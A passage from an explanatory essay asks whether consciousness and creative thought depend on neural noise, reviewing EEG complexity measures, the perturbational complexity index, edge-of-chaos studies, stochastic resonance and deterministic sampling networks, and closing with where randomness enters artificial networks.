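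They also propose treating disorders of consciousness with programs that vary the dose and timing of drugs, partly to stop patients from developing tolerance. This could be useful, but even if more patients recovered, that would not show that disorder is an ingredient of consciousness, because the reason might be that the drugs had kept working.

### Noise in a living body

A theory can make consciousness depend on life without making it depend on noise. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, for example, connects experience with the way living bodies regulate themselves. Living cells are bound to be noisy, but noise may simply come with being alive. All known conscious creatures also contain water, and it doesn't follow that water is part of what makes them conscious. A biological theory would need a further argument to show that noise contributes to experience.

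Seth also describes perception as the brain's best guess about what is causing its sensory signals, so noise in those signals can change what people perceive. Suppose someone expects a sound to come from straight ahead, but their ears indicate a source 10 degrees to the right. If the expectation and the signal are equally reliable, the best guess is 5 degrees. If noise makes the signal's variance four times as large, the best guess moves to 2 degrees, closer to what the person expected. The added noise changes where the person hears the sound, but it does not make the experience any more or less conscious.

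## Whether conscious brains are noisier than unconscious ones

If consciousness depends on irregular brain activity, as the constrained disorder principle implies, brain recordings should become more regular when people lose consciousness. They usually do, at least as measured by Lempel-Ziv complexity, the most common measure of this kind, which reflects how poorly a string of digits compresses. A file that repeats one sentence a thousand times compresses much more than a file of random characters, so its Lempel-Ziv complexity is lower.

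The calculation cuts a string into pieces from left to right. In the version that *Abnormal EEG Complexity and Functional Connectivity of Brain* describes, a piece ends as soon as it differs from every stretch that starts earlier in the string. The raw score is the number of pieces.

| String of 16 digits | Pieces | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0, 000000000000000 | 2 |
| Alternating | 0, 1, 01010101010101 | 3 |
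| Irregular | 0, 1, 10, 001, 0111, 0100, 1 | 7 |

After its first two digits, the alternating string only repeats them, so the third piece runs to the end. The irregular string keeps producing new combinations.

Brain recordings consist of voltages, so researchers first have to turn them into ones and zeros. In *Complexity of Multi-Dimensional Spontaneous EEG Decreases during Propofol Induced General Anaesthesia*, Schartner, Seth and colleagues (2015) used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They wrote a 1 whenever the activity at an electrode was stronger than the average for that electrode, and a 0 otherwise. They strung together the digits from all the electrodes, moment by moment, and compressed the result to score its irregularity. They then divided this score by the score for the same digits in shuffled order, so a result of 1 means the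 recording is as irregular as a random one.

### Anaesthesia, sleep and psychedelics

Schartner and colleagues analysed recordings from seven healthy people before and during anaesthesia with propofol. Complexity was higher during wakeful rest in all seven, and the difference was large in six. A single threshold could separate the two states in everyone. The result hardly changed when the team corrected for the strength of each frequency, so it does not just reflect the slow waves typical of anaesthesia. But even under anaesthesia, complexity was within 25% of that of shuffled data, so an anaesthetised cortex is still very irregular, only slightly less so than a waking one.

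Brain scans show a similar but small effect. In *Consciousness & Brain Functional Complexity in Propofol Anaesthesia*, the complexity of blood-oxygen signals fell by 0.029 on average from waking to moderate sedation, and by the same amount from waking to deep sedation in a second dataset. The spread of changes between people was about as large as the average fall.

The choice of frequencies also affects the result. *State-Dependent and Bandwidth-Specific Effects of Ketamine and Propofol on Electroencephalographic Complexity* reports that propofol lowered complexity at the front and towards the back of rats' brains when the analysis covered the full range of frequencies. When the analysis covered only frequencies below 55 hertz (cycles per second), complexity no longer fell at the front.

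Schartner and colleagues found slightly lower complexity under light sedation than in full wakefulness, but Sigawi and colleagues cite studies in which it rose, perhaps because low doses of some anaesthetics excite the brain.

Sigawi and colleagues report that EEG variability is lower in non-REM sleep, when people dream less, and close to waking levels in REM sleep, when vivid dreams are common. This fits the idea that variability goes with experience, not just with being awake.

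Psychedelic drugs raise complexity above its normal waking level. Toker, Pappas and colleagues (2022), in *Consciousness is supported by near-critical slow cortical electrodynamics*, found this by comparing 16 people on LSD with the same people on a placebo. They used magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head.

### The entropic brain hypothesis

The neuroscientist Robin Carhart-Harris and his colleagues proposed the entropic brain hypothesis to explain this pattern. As Schartner and colleagues summarise it, the randomness of brain activity rises and falls with "vividness of cognition". Coma, anaesthesia and deep sleep are at the low end, ordinary wakefulness is in the middle, and REM sleep and psychedelic states are at the high end.

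The hypothesis has better support at the low end than at the high end. It places REM sleep above wakefulness, but the studies Sigawi and colleagues cite found the two to be similar. A person on LSD may have stranger and more varied experiences than a sober person, but both are conscious, so the psychedelic results may reflect the range of a person's thoughts and perceptions more than whether the person is conscious.

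The main difficulty is that pure noise gets the highest possible score. Schartner and colleagues showed that a grid of random digits representing 25 channels scored 1. As they replaced the channels one at a time with copies of the first, the score fell towards zero. They also found that shuffling a waking person's recording raised its score. *Assessing the state of consciousness for individual patients using complex, statistical stimuli* reports that random strings also scored 1 on a similar measure.

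Static from a radio tuned between stations would therefore score higher than any waking brain. A high score is not enough to show that something is conscious, and a theory that equated consciousness with Lempel-Ziv complexity would imply that static is highly conscious. The score also does not measure whether the parts of a system affect one another. One electrode on each of 25 people's heads would probably give a higher score than 25 electrodes on one head, because the signals would have less in common.

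Supporters of the entropic brain hypothesis can reply that it applies only to brains, which never get close to pure noise. That is reasonable, but then some other feature must explain why irregular activity accompanies experience in brains but not in a radio.

### Measuring the response to a magnetic pulse

The perturbational complexity index avoids much of this problem by compressing the brain's response to a stimulus instead of its spontaneous activity. Casali and colleagues, including Giulio Tononi, introduced it in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (2013). Calculating it takes four steps.

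1. A coil held near the scalp produces a magnetic pulse, which sets off electrical activity in the cortex underneath.
2. EEG electrodes record the next 300 milliseconds. The researchers repeat the pulse many times and average the recordings, using 150 in the paper's main example.
3. A program estimates where in the cortex the averaged signals came from. It builds a grid of places and times, with a 1 wherever the response is too strong to be a chance fluctuation and a 0 everywhere else.
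4. The researchers calculate the grid's Lempel-Ziv complexity and adjust it for the proportion of ones and zeros.

The index is high only if the pulse affects many areas and they respond differently from one another. One volunteer scored 0.51 when awake. In non-REM sleep, the same pulse caused a brief response near the coil, and the index fell to 0.21. A stronger pulse caused a response across the whole cortex, but the areas all responded in much the same way, so the index was still only 0.23.

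| Condition | People | Range of the index |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Non-REM sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Anaesthesia with midazolam, xenon or propofol | 18 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

People with locked-in syndrome are fully aware but almost completely paralysed, so their scores are good evidence that the index does not depend on the ability to move. One sleeper scored 0.46 in REM sleep and reported a dream on waking.

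*Segregated brain state during hypnosis* gives 0.31 as the cut-off below which researchers generally consider a person unconscious. Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, chose a cut-off using 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious. It classified all of them correctly, though the test favoured it because the team had picked the cut-off that worked best for those people. More informatively, 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients (94.7%) scored above it. In a separate sample, *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* reports that 11 of 12 did.

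Some patients who seem unconscious also score above the cut-off. Casarotto and colleagues found this in 9 of 43 patients in a vegetative state, and the later study in 4 of 11. These patients may be conscious but unable to show it, or the index may be wrong about them. Nobody can yet check which is true, so the index's false-positive rate in such patients is unknown.

Something other than loss of consciousness can also lower the index, so it isn't a simple scale of how conscious someone is. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (Ziemann, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which people with schizophrenia, who were plainly conscious, had lower values than healthy people, both in their first episode and after years of illness.

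### What averaging removes

Averaging reduces random variation by a factor of the square root of the number of recordings. Suppose that the pulse causes a response of 3 microvolts, while background activity typically varies by 10 microvolts. The background hides the response in a single recording, but averaging 150 recordings reduces the background variation to about 0.8 microvolts, so the response stands out. Ziemann and colleagues say that researchers typically need more than 100 recordings for this reason.

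This makes the index very different from the complexity of spontaneous activity. If a cortex produced only noise, its spontaneous activity would score about 1, but the pulse would have no repeatable effect, so the grid would be almost empty. Casali's team considers the index reliable only when the pulse causes a clear response, so this cortex would not get a valid score. In a healthy brain, the index measures the complexity of the part of the response that is the same after every pulse. That part is more complex in conscious people, so their more complex activity cannot just be extra noise.

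Noise could still help to produce the repeatable response. The threshold unit described earlier responds to an input of 0.9 only when there is noise. If a pulse raised the input to that level, an average over 150 pulses would show a clear response only in the noisy unit. Averaging removes the variation from the result but keeps the noise's contribution to the response.

Averaging also removes variation that isn't noise. The brain is in a slightly different state when each pulse arrives, and a chaotic brain would amplify those differences into different responses. This variation in the responses would average out too, even if no chance were involved.

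### The border of chaos

Toker and colleagues tried to separate chaos from noise. They tested the idea that the slow electrical activity of a conscious cortex is near the border between stability, where small disturbances die away, and chaos, where they grow. A system near this border can respond flexibly to its inputs without being overwhelmed by small disturbances.

The study began with a computer model of the cortex, where the noise could be turned off to measure directly whether two similar runs moved apart. It ran the model with settings for waking, anaesthesia and seizures, and with 773 other settings. With the noise switched back on, Lempel-Ziv complexity was highest near the border between order and chaos and fell on both sides of it. The model's waking state was slightly on the chaotic side.

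Nobody can turn off the noise in a real brain, so the team used a statistical method called the 0–1 chaos test. It uses a signal to steer an imaginary walker across a flat surface. The walker stays within a limited area if the signal is regular and gradually wanders away if it is chaotic. The test produces a number, K, which is near 0 for regular signals and near 1 for strongly chaotic ones. In the model, K correlated strongly (0.84) with the true amount of chaos.

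A random signal would also make the walker wander, so the test works only if the signal is mostly deterministic. Toker and colleagues checked this by comparing the recordings with artificial signals. They concluded that the slow activity was mostly deterministic and that its level of randomness did not differ between brain states. They then compared each altered state with normal waking or, for LSD, with a placebo.

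| State | Subjects | Chaos in slow activity | Lempel-Ziv complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia | 3 people and 2 macaques | Higher | Lower |
| Generalised seizure | 3 people | Lower | Lower |
| LSD | 16 people | Slightly lower | Higher |

Under anaesthesia, slow activity became less predictable over time, while the recording as a whole became easier to compress. One would not expect this if conscious brains were simply noisier. Toker and colleagues think that consciousness fades when the cortex moves away from the border between stable and chaotic activity in either direction, and that LSD brings the cortex closer to that border. People whose slow activity became less chaotic on LSD tended to report a more intense experience.

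The team turned K into a score for closeness to the border. The score is 0 when K is 0, rises to 1 when K reaches a chosen peak, and falls back to 0 when K is 1. They tried 19 values for the peak. Only 0.85 gave a significant difference between conscious and unconscious states after they corrected for the number of attempts. With that peak, the score also rose as consciousness returned in all four brain-injured patients they followed.

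These results are preliminary. The samples of unconscious subjects were small, and the four patients had received painkillers and anaesthetics at times that the team could not match to the recordings. When the patients were unconscious, brain activity became more chaotic in three of them and less chaotic in the fourth. K is also sensitive to how researchers prepare the data.

The finding that the activity was mostly deterministic applies only to its slow components, because the team removed everything faster than about 3 cycles per second before testing for chaos. Slow activity combines signals from huge numbers of neurons, so much of the randomness of single cells would have averaged out. Ion channels and synapses could therefore be very noisy even though the combined signal is smooth.

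The assumption about determinism also affects the result. An earlier study by Solovey and colleagues concluded that propofol makes macaques' brain activity more stable, not less. Two of its four datasets came from the same recordings that Toker and colleagues used. But Solovey's team treated the activity as a simple system driven by random noise, and used "stable" to mean only that the activity would not grow without limit, so the two conclusions do not directly contradict each other.

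More recent work has extended the idea to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays signals to and from the cortex. *Advances in local field potential research in prolonged disorders of consciousness* describes a 2024 study by Toker's group in which cortical and thalamic activity were both close to the border during waking, and this closeness predicted how much information passed between them. The review describes anaesthesia as a state of "supercritical stability", which does not fit the group's 2022 report of stronger chaos. It also says that nobody has yet directly tested closeness to the border in thalamic recordings from patients with prolonged disorders of consciousness. *From structure to experience* notes that only a few studies have looked at whether psychedelics bring the brain closer to the border.

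Toker and colleagues also review evidence against a simple link between noise and consciousness: by some measures, conscious brains are less noisy than unconscious ones. The brain's response to a stimulus varies less from trial to trial when people consciously perceive the stimulus, and attention also reduces this variation. The anaesthetic desflurane makes the timing of neurons' spikes more variable.

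### Adding electrical noise to the cortex

All these studies compare states that differ in many ways. A more direct approach is to add noise to a brain and see what changes. In transcranial random noise stimulation, electrodes on the scalp deliver a weak current that varies at random, typically hundreds of times a second.

In 2016, Onno van der Groen and Nicole Wenderoth applied a randomly fluctuating electric current over the visual cortex of volunteers who were trying to detect faint visual stimuli. A moderate amount of noise improved their accuracy by roughly 10%, while more noise helped less.

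The threshold unit shows how this could happen. Moderate noise makes it fire far more often for a faint picture than for a blank screen, but very strong noise makes it fire almost equally often for both.

People can sometimes guess correctly about a stimulus they say they did not see, so the noise may have improved detection by helping unconscious processing, without changing what people experienced. To test whether their experience changed, an experiment would also have to ask volunteers how clearly they saw each stimulus, and include blank trials to check whether the noise simply made them more willing to say they saw something. If the stimuli did look clearer, that would show that noise can affect what people see, but seeing might still not require noise.

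In 2017, Mauro Mancuso and colleagues reported that random noise stimulation, which passes a weak current through the scalp, did not improve behaviour or brain measurements in people in a vegetative state. This is only weak evidence against a role for noise, because such a current may not restore whatever the injury destroyed.

### Chaos, chance and cause

Lempel-Ziv complexity would be the same whether a brain's variability came from chaos or chance. If someone turns the chaotic series described earlier into digits, writing 1 for values above 0.5 and 0 for the rest, the digits have the same statistics as fair coin tosses and are just as hard to compress. The perturbational complexity index would not reveal the difference either, because averaging removes both kinds of variation.

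Short-term prediction could distinguish chaos from chance. Suppose a researcher finds two moments when a brain is in nearly the same state. If the brain is chaotic, its activity after those moments should stay similar for a while, and for longer if the starting states were closer. If chance dominates, the activity should diverge quickly, however close the starting states were. The test is very difficult in practice because no recording captures the whole state of a brain, and the effects of an unrecorded difference would look like chance.

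Researchers could also tell chaos from chance if they could silence the random opening of ion channels. Most of the variability that came from chance would disappear, while chaotic variability would continue. If people still had normal experiences, microscopic noise would not be necessary for experience, although chaos might be.

Neither result would show that irregular activity causes experience. Drugs such as propofol also change much else in the brain. *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* argues that disturbing the brain reveals things that passive recordings miss. But the magnetic pulse only measures how complex the brain's response is. To find out whether that complexity affects experience, researchers would have to change it while keeping everything else the same.

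Consciousness could also cause the extra complexity rather than result from it. An awake person sees, hears and thinks about many different things, which makes brain activity more varied, just as a film is harder to compress than a still photograph. Much of the extra complexity in conscious brains may therefore be information about what the person is experiencing rather than noise.

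## Whether thinking in a brain depends on noise

Noise could help a brain think even if it adds nothing to experience. It could lift a weak signal over a threshold, push activity out of a state where it would otherwise stay, or let a network run through several interpretations of the same information. Most of the evidence comes from computer models, because experimenters cannot switch off the noise in a living brain as they can in a model.

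### Stochastic resonance

In stochastic resonance, a moderate amount of noise helps a system with a threshold respond to a signal too weak to cross the threshold alone. The threshold unit described earlier behaves this way. Suppose its input is 0.9 when a faint signal is present and 0.5 when it is absent.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Fires when the signal is present | Fires when it is absent |
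|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | Never |
| 0.1 | 16% | Almost never |
| 0.2 | 31% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 16% |
| 5 | 49% | 46% |

The unit separates the two cases best with a moderate amount of noise. The volunteers under electrical stimulation also detected faint images best with a moderate amount.

Lowering a noiseless unit's threshold to 0.7 would make it detect the signal better than adding any amount of noise would. But noise also makes the response graded, so the number of units firing in a group shows how strong their input is. *Noise Enhancement of Neural Information Processing* describes a model neuron in which synaptic noise likewise makes the response to a stimulus probabilistic.

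Fixed differences between units would have the same effect. If 100 noiseless units had thresholds normally distributed around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, an input of 0.9 would make about 31 of them fire, the same ones every time.

Stochastic resonance also has little to do with new ideas. Palmer and O'Shea (2015) point out in *Solving difficult problems creatively* that it makes neurons follow a signal more dependably. New ideas seem to require noise that leads the brain to thoughts the signal would not have produced.

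### Getting out of a stable state

A group of neurons that excite one another can sustain a pattern of activity after its cause has ended. Such a pattern, called an attractor, may represent a memory or a decision. Modellers often picture it as a valley with a ball that stays at the bottom until something pushes it over a ridge into the next valley.

In Rolls's theory, cortical neurons sit close to their firing thresholds, so noise, in the form of small random differences in the timing of spikes, can decide between two options when the evidence is nearly even. It can also make memory jump from one stored pattern to another. The direction of these jumps depends on how strongly the patterns are connected, since the noise itself has no direction.

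For example, suppose someone is thinking about the beach. A push of 2 units would carry them over a low ridge to the thought of sailing, and a push of 4 units would carry them over a high ridge to income tax. If the pushes in each direction follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, about 2.3% are strong enough to reach sailing and 0.003% to reach tax, so sailing is some 700 times as likely. Doubling the noise raises the chances to 16% and 2.3%. The person's mind then wanders much more often, and sailing is only about seven times as likely as tax.

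Rolls considers these jumps a key feature of human creativity. They produce ideas related to a theme, and people then reason about whether an idea is worth keeping. He and his colleagues have simulated networks of spiking neurons and shown that noise can cause such jumps, but not that people's original ideas begin with them. Rolls also treats the nearly random timing of spikes as a sign that the brain is non-deterministic, which he thinks gives people some freedom of thought. But the balanced networks of van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky produce similar timing without any chance events.

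Perception offers a more direct way to study such jumps. When one eye sees stripes tilted left and the other sees stripes tilted right, a person usually perceives one set at a time, and the two alternate at irregular intervals. This is called binocular rivalry. According to *Dynamic properties of internal noise probed by modulating binocular rivalry*, successful models combine inhibition between two groups of neurons, one for each set of stripes, with adaptation (the active group's response gradually weakens) and noise.

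*A Common Neurodynamical Mechanism Could Mediate Externally Induced and Intrinsically Generated Transitions* shows mathematically that, without noise, its model stays with one image forever if adaptation is weak and switches at a regular rhythm if adaptation is strong. *Does V1 response suppression initiate binocular rivalry?* notes that regular switching does not match what people report. In this kind of model, then, adaptation can cause switches without noise, but noise is needed to make them irregular.

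*Bistable Perception Modeled as Competing Stochastic Integrations at Two Levels* (Gigante, Mattia and colleagues, 2009) spreads the noise over many small groups of neurons, each of which changes state at random. In this model, perception switches when enough groups have changed.

van der Groen, Mattingley and Wenderoth (2019), in *Altering brain dynamics with transcranial random noise stimulation*, tested the role of noise by adding some. In the first experiment they added it to the images, and in the second they applied a randomly varying current over the visual cortex. Between clear views of one image, people often see a mixture of both, and with faint images the noise shortened these mixed periods.

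| Faint images | People | Typical mixed period without added noise | With added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the images | 10 | 1.29 seconds | 1.08 seconds |
| Noise over the visual cortex | 15 | 2.05 seconds | 1.79 seconds |

Noise had no significant effect on mixed periods with high-contrast images. It also did not make perception switch significantly more often. The team's computer model had predicted 28% more switches for faint images, but the volunteers' switches rose by only 4% or 5%, which could be due to chance. The team thinks the noise probably made the faint stripes look stronger. If so, the experiment is better evidence for stochastic resonance than for the idea that noise drives the switches. However, the samples were small, and the noise level may not have been right for every volunteer.

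### Running through the possibilities

Switching can be useful in itself if a network spends more time on the likelier interpretations. An animal seen at dusk might have a 70% chance of being a dog and a 30% chance of being a fox. A network could represent this by being in its "dog" pattern 70% of the time and in its "fox" pattern the rest. Each moment would be a sample from the possibilities, as each dart is in the estimate of pi. The share of "dog" samples would typically be off by about 14 percentage points with ten independent samples, and by about 5 with 100.

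Buesing, Bill and colleagues (2011), in *Neural Dynamics as Sampling*, showed mathematically that randomly firing neurons can do this under certain conditions. *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex* adds the testable prediction that the variability of neurons' responses, not their average, represents how uncertain the brain is about what it sees. The theory accounts for the structure of the variability in recordings from the primary visual cortex.

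If this is right, some of what looks like noise in a network's activity encodes information about the animal at dusk. The information is in the spread of the activity, and nothing about the animal determines whether "dog" or "fox" comes up at a particular instant.

Sampling also explains why cells become less variable just after a picture appears, since seeing the picture rules out many possibilities. But *Where's the Noise?* reports that a fully deterministic network that learned from its inputs also showed some of the features expected of sampling, so finding those features in a brain does not show that chance produced them. Researchers have not settled whether brains sample. *Combining sampling and attractor dynamics in spiking models of head direction systems* extends the idea to the cells that track which way an animal is facing, and presents it as a source of hypotheses for experimenters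 to test.

### Thin nerve fibres and new ideas

Palmer and O'Shea connect noise with creativity through the brain's need to save energy. Thick axons carry spikes quickly and reliably, but recharging them after each burst takes a lot of energy. Thin axons use less energy, but in the thinnest, the current through a single ion channel may be enough to set off a spike, so channels opening at random can disturb the message. Their examples of noisy axons are about 0.1 micrometres across, while axons wider than 1 micrometre are reliable.

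They suggest that the brain alternates between two modes. In one, it spreads its energy over many thin, noisy neurons, and ideas come up partly at random. In the other, it concentrates its energy on fewer, thicker neurons, which work through an idea step by step. For example, someone trying to work out whether the square root of 2 is a fraction might think of the geometry of circles, pursue it carefully and get nowhere. After a rest, the properties of even numbers might come to mind, and careful work on those would produce the proof.

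Palmer (2020), in *Human Creativity and Consciousness*, applies this to Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The crucial step is to multiply together all the primes on a supposedly complete list and add one, which gives a number that none of them divides. Palmer imagines that the thought of adding some number came to Euclid by chance while he was relaxing, and that he then worked out by careful reasoning that the number should be one. Palmer quotes the mathematicians J. E. Littlewood and Andrew Wiles, who both describe insight arriving during relaxation after intense work.

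Researchers have measured the width of axons in human brains (about half a micrometre on average in the tissue Palmer cites) and simulated how channel noise disturbs thin ones. The rest is inference, because neither paper reports measurements showing that energy moves from thick neurons to thin ones when a person relaxes, or that noisier activity precedes better ideas. A break could help for other reasons, such as giving an unsuccessful approach time to fade from memory. Palmer calls his view speculative and says he is not a neuroscientist.

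A puzzle of Turing's, which Palmer and O'Shea repeat, shows how random search can help. The task is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A methodical search risks spending a long time in a stretch with no solutions. The only answer is 81, so counting up from 50 finds it on the 32nd try, while counting down from 200 takes 120 tries. Trying the numbers in random order takes 76 tries on average. That is slower than counting up, but it does not depend on choosing a good starting point. Any order unrelated to where the answer lies would give the same protection, including a shuffled list printed years ago.

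Palmer and O'Shea nevertheless doubt that chaos could replace quantum noise, which they regard as the ultimate source of the randomness in thin axons. They argue that the irregularity of a chaotic system varies over time, that chaos would not obviously affect thin axons more than thick ones, and that a brain saves energy by letting quantum noise in. They add that nobody knows enough to be definite. These arguments give reason to expect that evolution used molecular noise, but they do not show that a brain with another source of randomness would have fewer ideas.

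They also think quantum noise could explain how people understand Gödel's theorem, because no finite algorithm reproduces such noise. But a random process can only suggest a line of thought. The person still has to see that the argument works, and in their own theory the reliable, deterministic mode does this checking.

### Palmer on nearby alternatives

In the second half of his paper, Palmer proposes that being conscious of an object means perceiving it as something that exists independently of the rest of the scene. Someone who is conscious of a cup on a table senses that the cup could have been elsewhere while the table stayed put. On this view, consciousness is an awareness of nearby counterfactual worlds, meaning slightly different ways things might have been. Palmer thinks the same awareness explains why people feel that they could have acted differently.

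He connects this with quantum physics, where calculating what a particle will do requires including paths it might have taken. He says this could matter in the brain's ion channels, citing a model by Summhammer and colleagues in which quantum effects lasting about a trillionth of a second help potassium ions pass through. He suggests that awareness of alternatives arises from these effects together with memory.

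Palmer would need to explain how the possible paths of a potassium ion in the channel could inform anyone about the possible positions of a cup. Memory alone seems to be enough, since a person who has moved many cups has good reason to expect that this one can move. A chess program running on ordinary chips also evaluates moves it never makes. The proposal also gives noise no direct part in experience, because the quantum paths it invokes are not random fluctuations.

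### Slow waves before an answer

Experimenters can record spontaneous fluctuations in the cortex's activity, which rise and fall over a few seconds even when a person is resting. The neuroscientist Rafael Malach proposes in *The neuronal basis of human creativity* (2024) that ideas originate in these fluctuations, which search unconsciously through possible solutions. When one happens to reach a good solution, activity grows rapidly, crosses the threshold of awareness and produces an "aha" moment.

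He and a colleague tested part of this with brain scans. Volunteers thought of as many names as they could beginning with a given letter. In a control task, they repeated one name at the same times. Activity built up over a second or more before each new name. People whose resting fluctuations rose more slowly also had a slower build-up. This correlation did not appear in the control task, so it is less likely to reflect only differences in how quickly people's blood flow responds.

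In another study, patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons tried to recall famous faces or famous places. Fluctuations grew in the brain areas specialised for whichever category they were trying to recall. Effort can therefore direct the fluctuations towards a subject, which would explain why a composer looking for a melody comes up with musical ideas rather than unrelated ones.

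These studies link the fluctuations to retrieving memories. Malach defines creativity as producing something both new and significant, but listing names that begin with M produces nothing new or significant. He could reply that invention uses the same mechanism, but the experiments did not test that.

Malach says that the source of the fluctuations is unknown but is probably noise in individual neurons. As evidence, he cites a model in which a network turns fast random inputs into slow waves, and the observation that even small groups of neurons in a dish fluctuate. Toker and colleagues, however, concluded that the slow electrical activity of the cortex is mostly deterministic. The two groups used different recordings and methods, so this does not refute Malach, but it makes chaotic activity a serious alternative. His search process would work with either noise or chaos, as long as the fluctuations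 covered enough of the possibilities.

### Noise while learning to remember

Thinking also requires holding things in mind. In *Random noise promotes slow heterogeneous synaptic dynamics important for robust working memory*, Rungratsameetaweemana, Kim and colleagues found that noise helped a model do this, though it might be expected to interfere. They published the model in January 2025, according to Choi (2025) in *Harnessing Chaos*.

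Each artificial network had 200 units, 80% of them excitatory and 20% inhibitory. A network received a positive or negative pulse, waited a quarter of a second, received another pulse and had to indicate whether the two matched. The team trained 50 networks without internal noise and 50 at each of three noise levels, and stopped training any network that had not learned the task within 20,000 trials. All 50 networks at the highest noise level learned the task, compared with 33 of the 50 without internal noise. The networks trained at the highest noise level also performed better under disturbances and with delays longer than those used in training.

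The networks could adjust how long the effect of each unit's signals lasted. In networks trained with noise, the signals of inhibitory units faded more slowly, which seems to have helped keep the first pulse in memory. Setting these times to their maximum in a network trained without noise made it perform worse, so the noise must have changed the network in other ways too.

Noise gave no such advantage in two tasks that required little or no memory, and it slowed training in both, so it does not help networks in general. Two-thirds of the networks learned the memory task without the added noise, although Rungratsameetaweemana told Choi that noise might be essential for computations like memory.

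### Spikes borrowed from other networks

Pecevski, Buesing and Maass (2011), in *Probabilistic Inference in General Graphical Models through Sampling in Stochastic Networks*, described features such as trial-to-trial variability as necessary for the sampling their networks perform. Dold, Bytschok and colleagues (2018), in *Stochasticity from function*, showed that this variability need not come from noisy parts.

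Models of sampling usually give every neuron a stream of random spikes from outside. Dold and colleagues removed these streams and instead connected many small networks of deterministic model neurons to one another. Each network had its own set of probabilities to represent. The spikes it received were signals in the networks that sent them, but they acted as noise because they were unrelated to its own task.

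Borrowed spikes are imperfect noise because neurons that have just fired tend to fire again at regular intervals, and because two neurons may receive spikes from the same source. Dold and colleagues worked out how these patterns distort the sampling and showed that a network can correct for them by adjusting its connection strengths as it learns.

They tested 100 networks of six neurons each. They scored each network by the mismatch between the probabilities it should represent and those it produced, with zero for a perfect match. The typical score was 0.00106, compared with 0.00105 for networks that received ideal random spikes. On a chip with analogue neurons, the connected networks scored 0.040 and those with random spikes scored 0.025, so replacing the random spikes made the match somewhat worse there. Because the chip's parts vary physically, only the computer simulations were strictly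 deterministic.

Larger versions of these networks recognised handwritten characters correctly 91.5% of the time, against 94.0% for a standard model that uses random numbers. Dold and colleagues also showed one network the top part of a letter that could be a B or an R. The network alternated between complete images of the two, much as perception does in binocular rivalry. Given only the bottom line of an L, it moved among images of L, E, Z and C.

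### Chaos inside one network

A network can also generate its own variation. Terada and Toyoizumi (2024), in *Chaotic neural dynamics facilitate probabilistic computations through sampling*, trained a network to estimate the direction of an object from two groups of unreliable sensory cells. The network output one direction at each of 200 time steps, and the share of steps on which it gave each direction had to match that direction's correct probability. In one example, it had to give one direction 68% of the time and another 29%.

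During training, the program gave the neurons small random nudges and used the results to decide which connections to change. Terada and Toyoizumi then switched the nudges off, leaving a deterministic network that still sampled almost correctly. The network was not chaotic at first but became chaotic as its performance improved. A slight change to its starting state soon led to completely different activity, but the proportion of each answer hardly changed. When the sensory cells were silent, the network gave each direction as its answer about as often as that direction had occurred during training.

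Chaudhuri and Handebagh (2024), in *Harnessing and modulating chaos to sample from neural generative models*, used chaos to move a network between memories. They stored ten patterns in a network of 200 units and added a second set of connections with random strengths. When these connections were weak, the network settled into one of the stored patterns. When they were strong, its activity became chaotic and moved away from all ten. Weakening them again let the network settle into another pattern. Alternating between weak and strong connections therefore produced a series of memories without any noise.

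This resembles Palmer and O'Shea's alternation between exploring and working things out, with chaos in place of noisy axons. The simulation does not yet reproduce the jumps that Rolls describes. Its ten patterns were random, so it could not show whether a network would tend to move to a related idea.

Chaudhuri and Handebagh think chaos has some advantages over noise in single neurons. A cortical neuron has so many inputs that independent noise in them tends to average out, whereas chaotic variation grows with the size of the network. A brain could also speed up or slow down the sampling by changing how excitable its neurons are. They demonstrated this with a chaotic network connected to a program that generates pictures of faces. Strengthening the network's connections made the faces change faster, and weakening them slowed the changes. They acknowledge that a pseudorandom generator would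 be more efficient on an ordinary computer.

### Randomness or unrelated variation

The results with deterministic networks make it very unlikely that thought in general needs physical randomness. Even the models used to show the benefits of noise normally get it from pseudorandom generators, so those benefits do not depend on indeterminism. Someone who thinks that real creativity is different would have to identify something that quantum noise contributes to an idea and a good pseudorandom generator cannot.

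How much variation thought needs depends on the kind of thinking. Multiplying 23 by 17 needs none, and noise can only cause mistakes. A brain needs a push to leave an unsuccessful line of thought, but tired neurons could provide it without noise, as adaptation does in the models of rivalry. Sampling is the most demanding, because each possibility has to come up roughly in proportion to its probability.

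Search and sampling both go wrong if the variation is correlated with the problem. A person who always tries algebra before geometry will keep missing a solution that requires the opposite order. The safest source of variation is therefore one unrelated to the task, which is why spikes from a network doing something else work so well. Those spikes can be fully determined and carry a lot of information about other matters, and still be noise for the network that receives them.

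These conclusions come from small networks performing simple tasks, and none of the deterministic models has produced anything like Euclid's proof. The Japanese research institute RIKEN (2024) reports, in an article about the chaotic sampling model, that Toyoizumi next wants to study what kind of fluctuations lead to creative ideas.

The models also don't show which source of variation real brains use. Dold and colleagues consider ion-channel noise too weak for efficient exploration, while Palmer and O'Shea think thin axons make it strong enough to matter. Both could be partly right if, as Chaudhuri and Handebagh suggest, chaotic networks amplify small random events in their neurons and synapses. Removing those events would then change which idea a person had at a given moment, but the remaining chaos might produce just as many ideas.

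## Whether an artificial network needs noise to think richly

Engineers can switch off the noise in an artificial network and run it again, which nobody can do with a brain. Without its random numbers, a language model gives the same answer to the same question every time, apart from the rounding effects described earlier. What it loses depends on where the randomness was.

### Where the randomness comes in

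A network usually begins training with random weights. Training then adjusts each weight in many small steps to reduce the network's errors. If two units in the same layer start with identical connections, they compute the same thing, receive the same corrections and stay identical. A layer of 1,000 such units would be no more useful than one unit. Random starting weights prevent this, but a fixed list of suitably unequal numbers could too.

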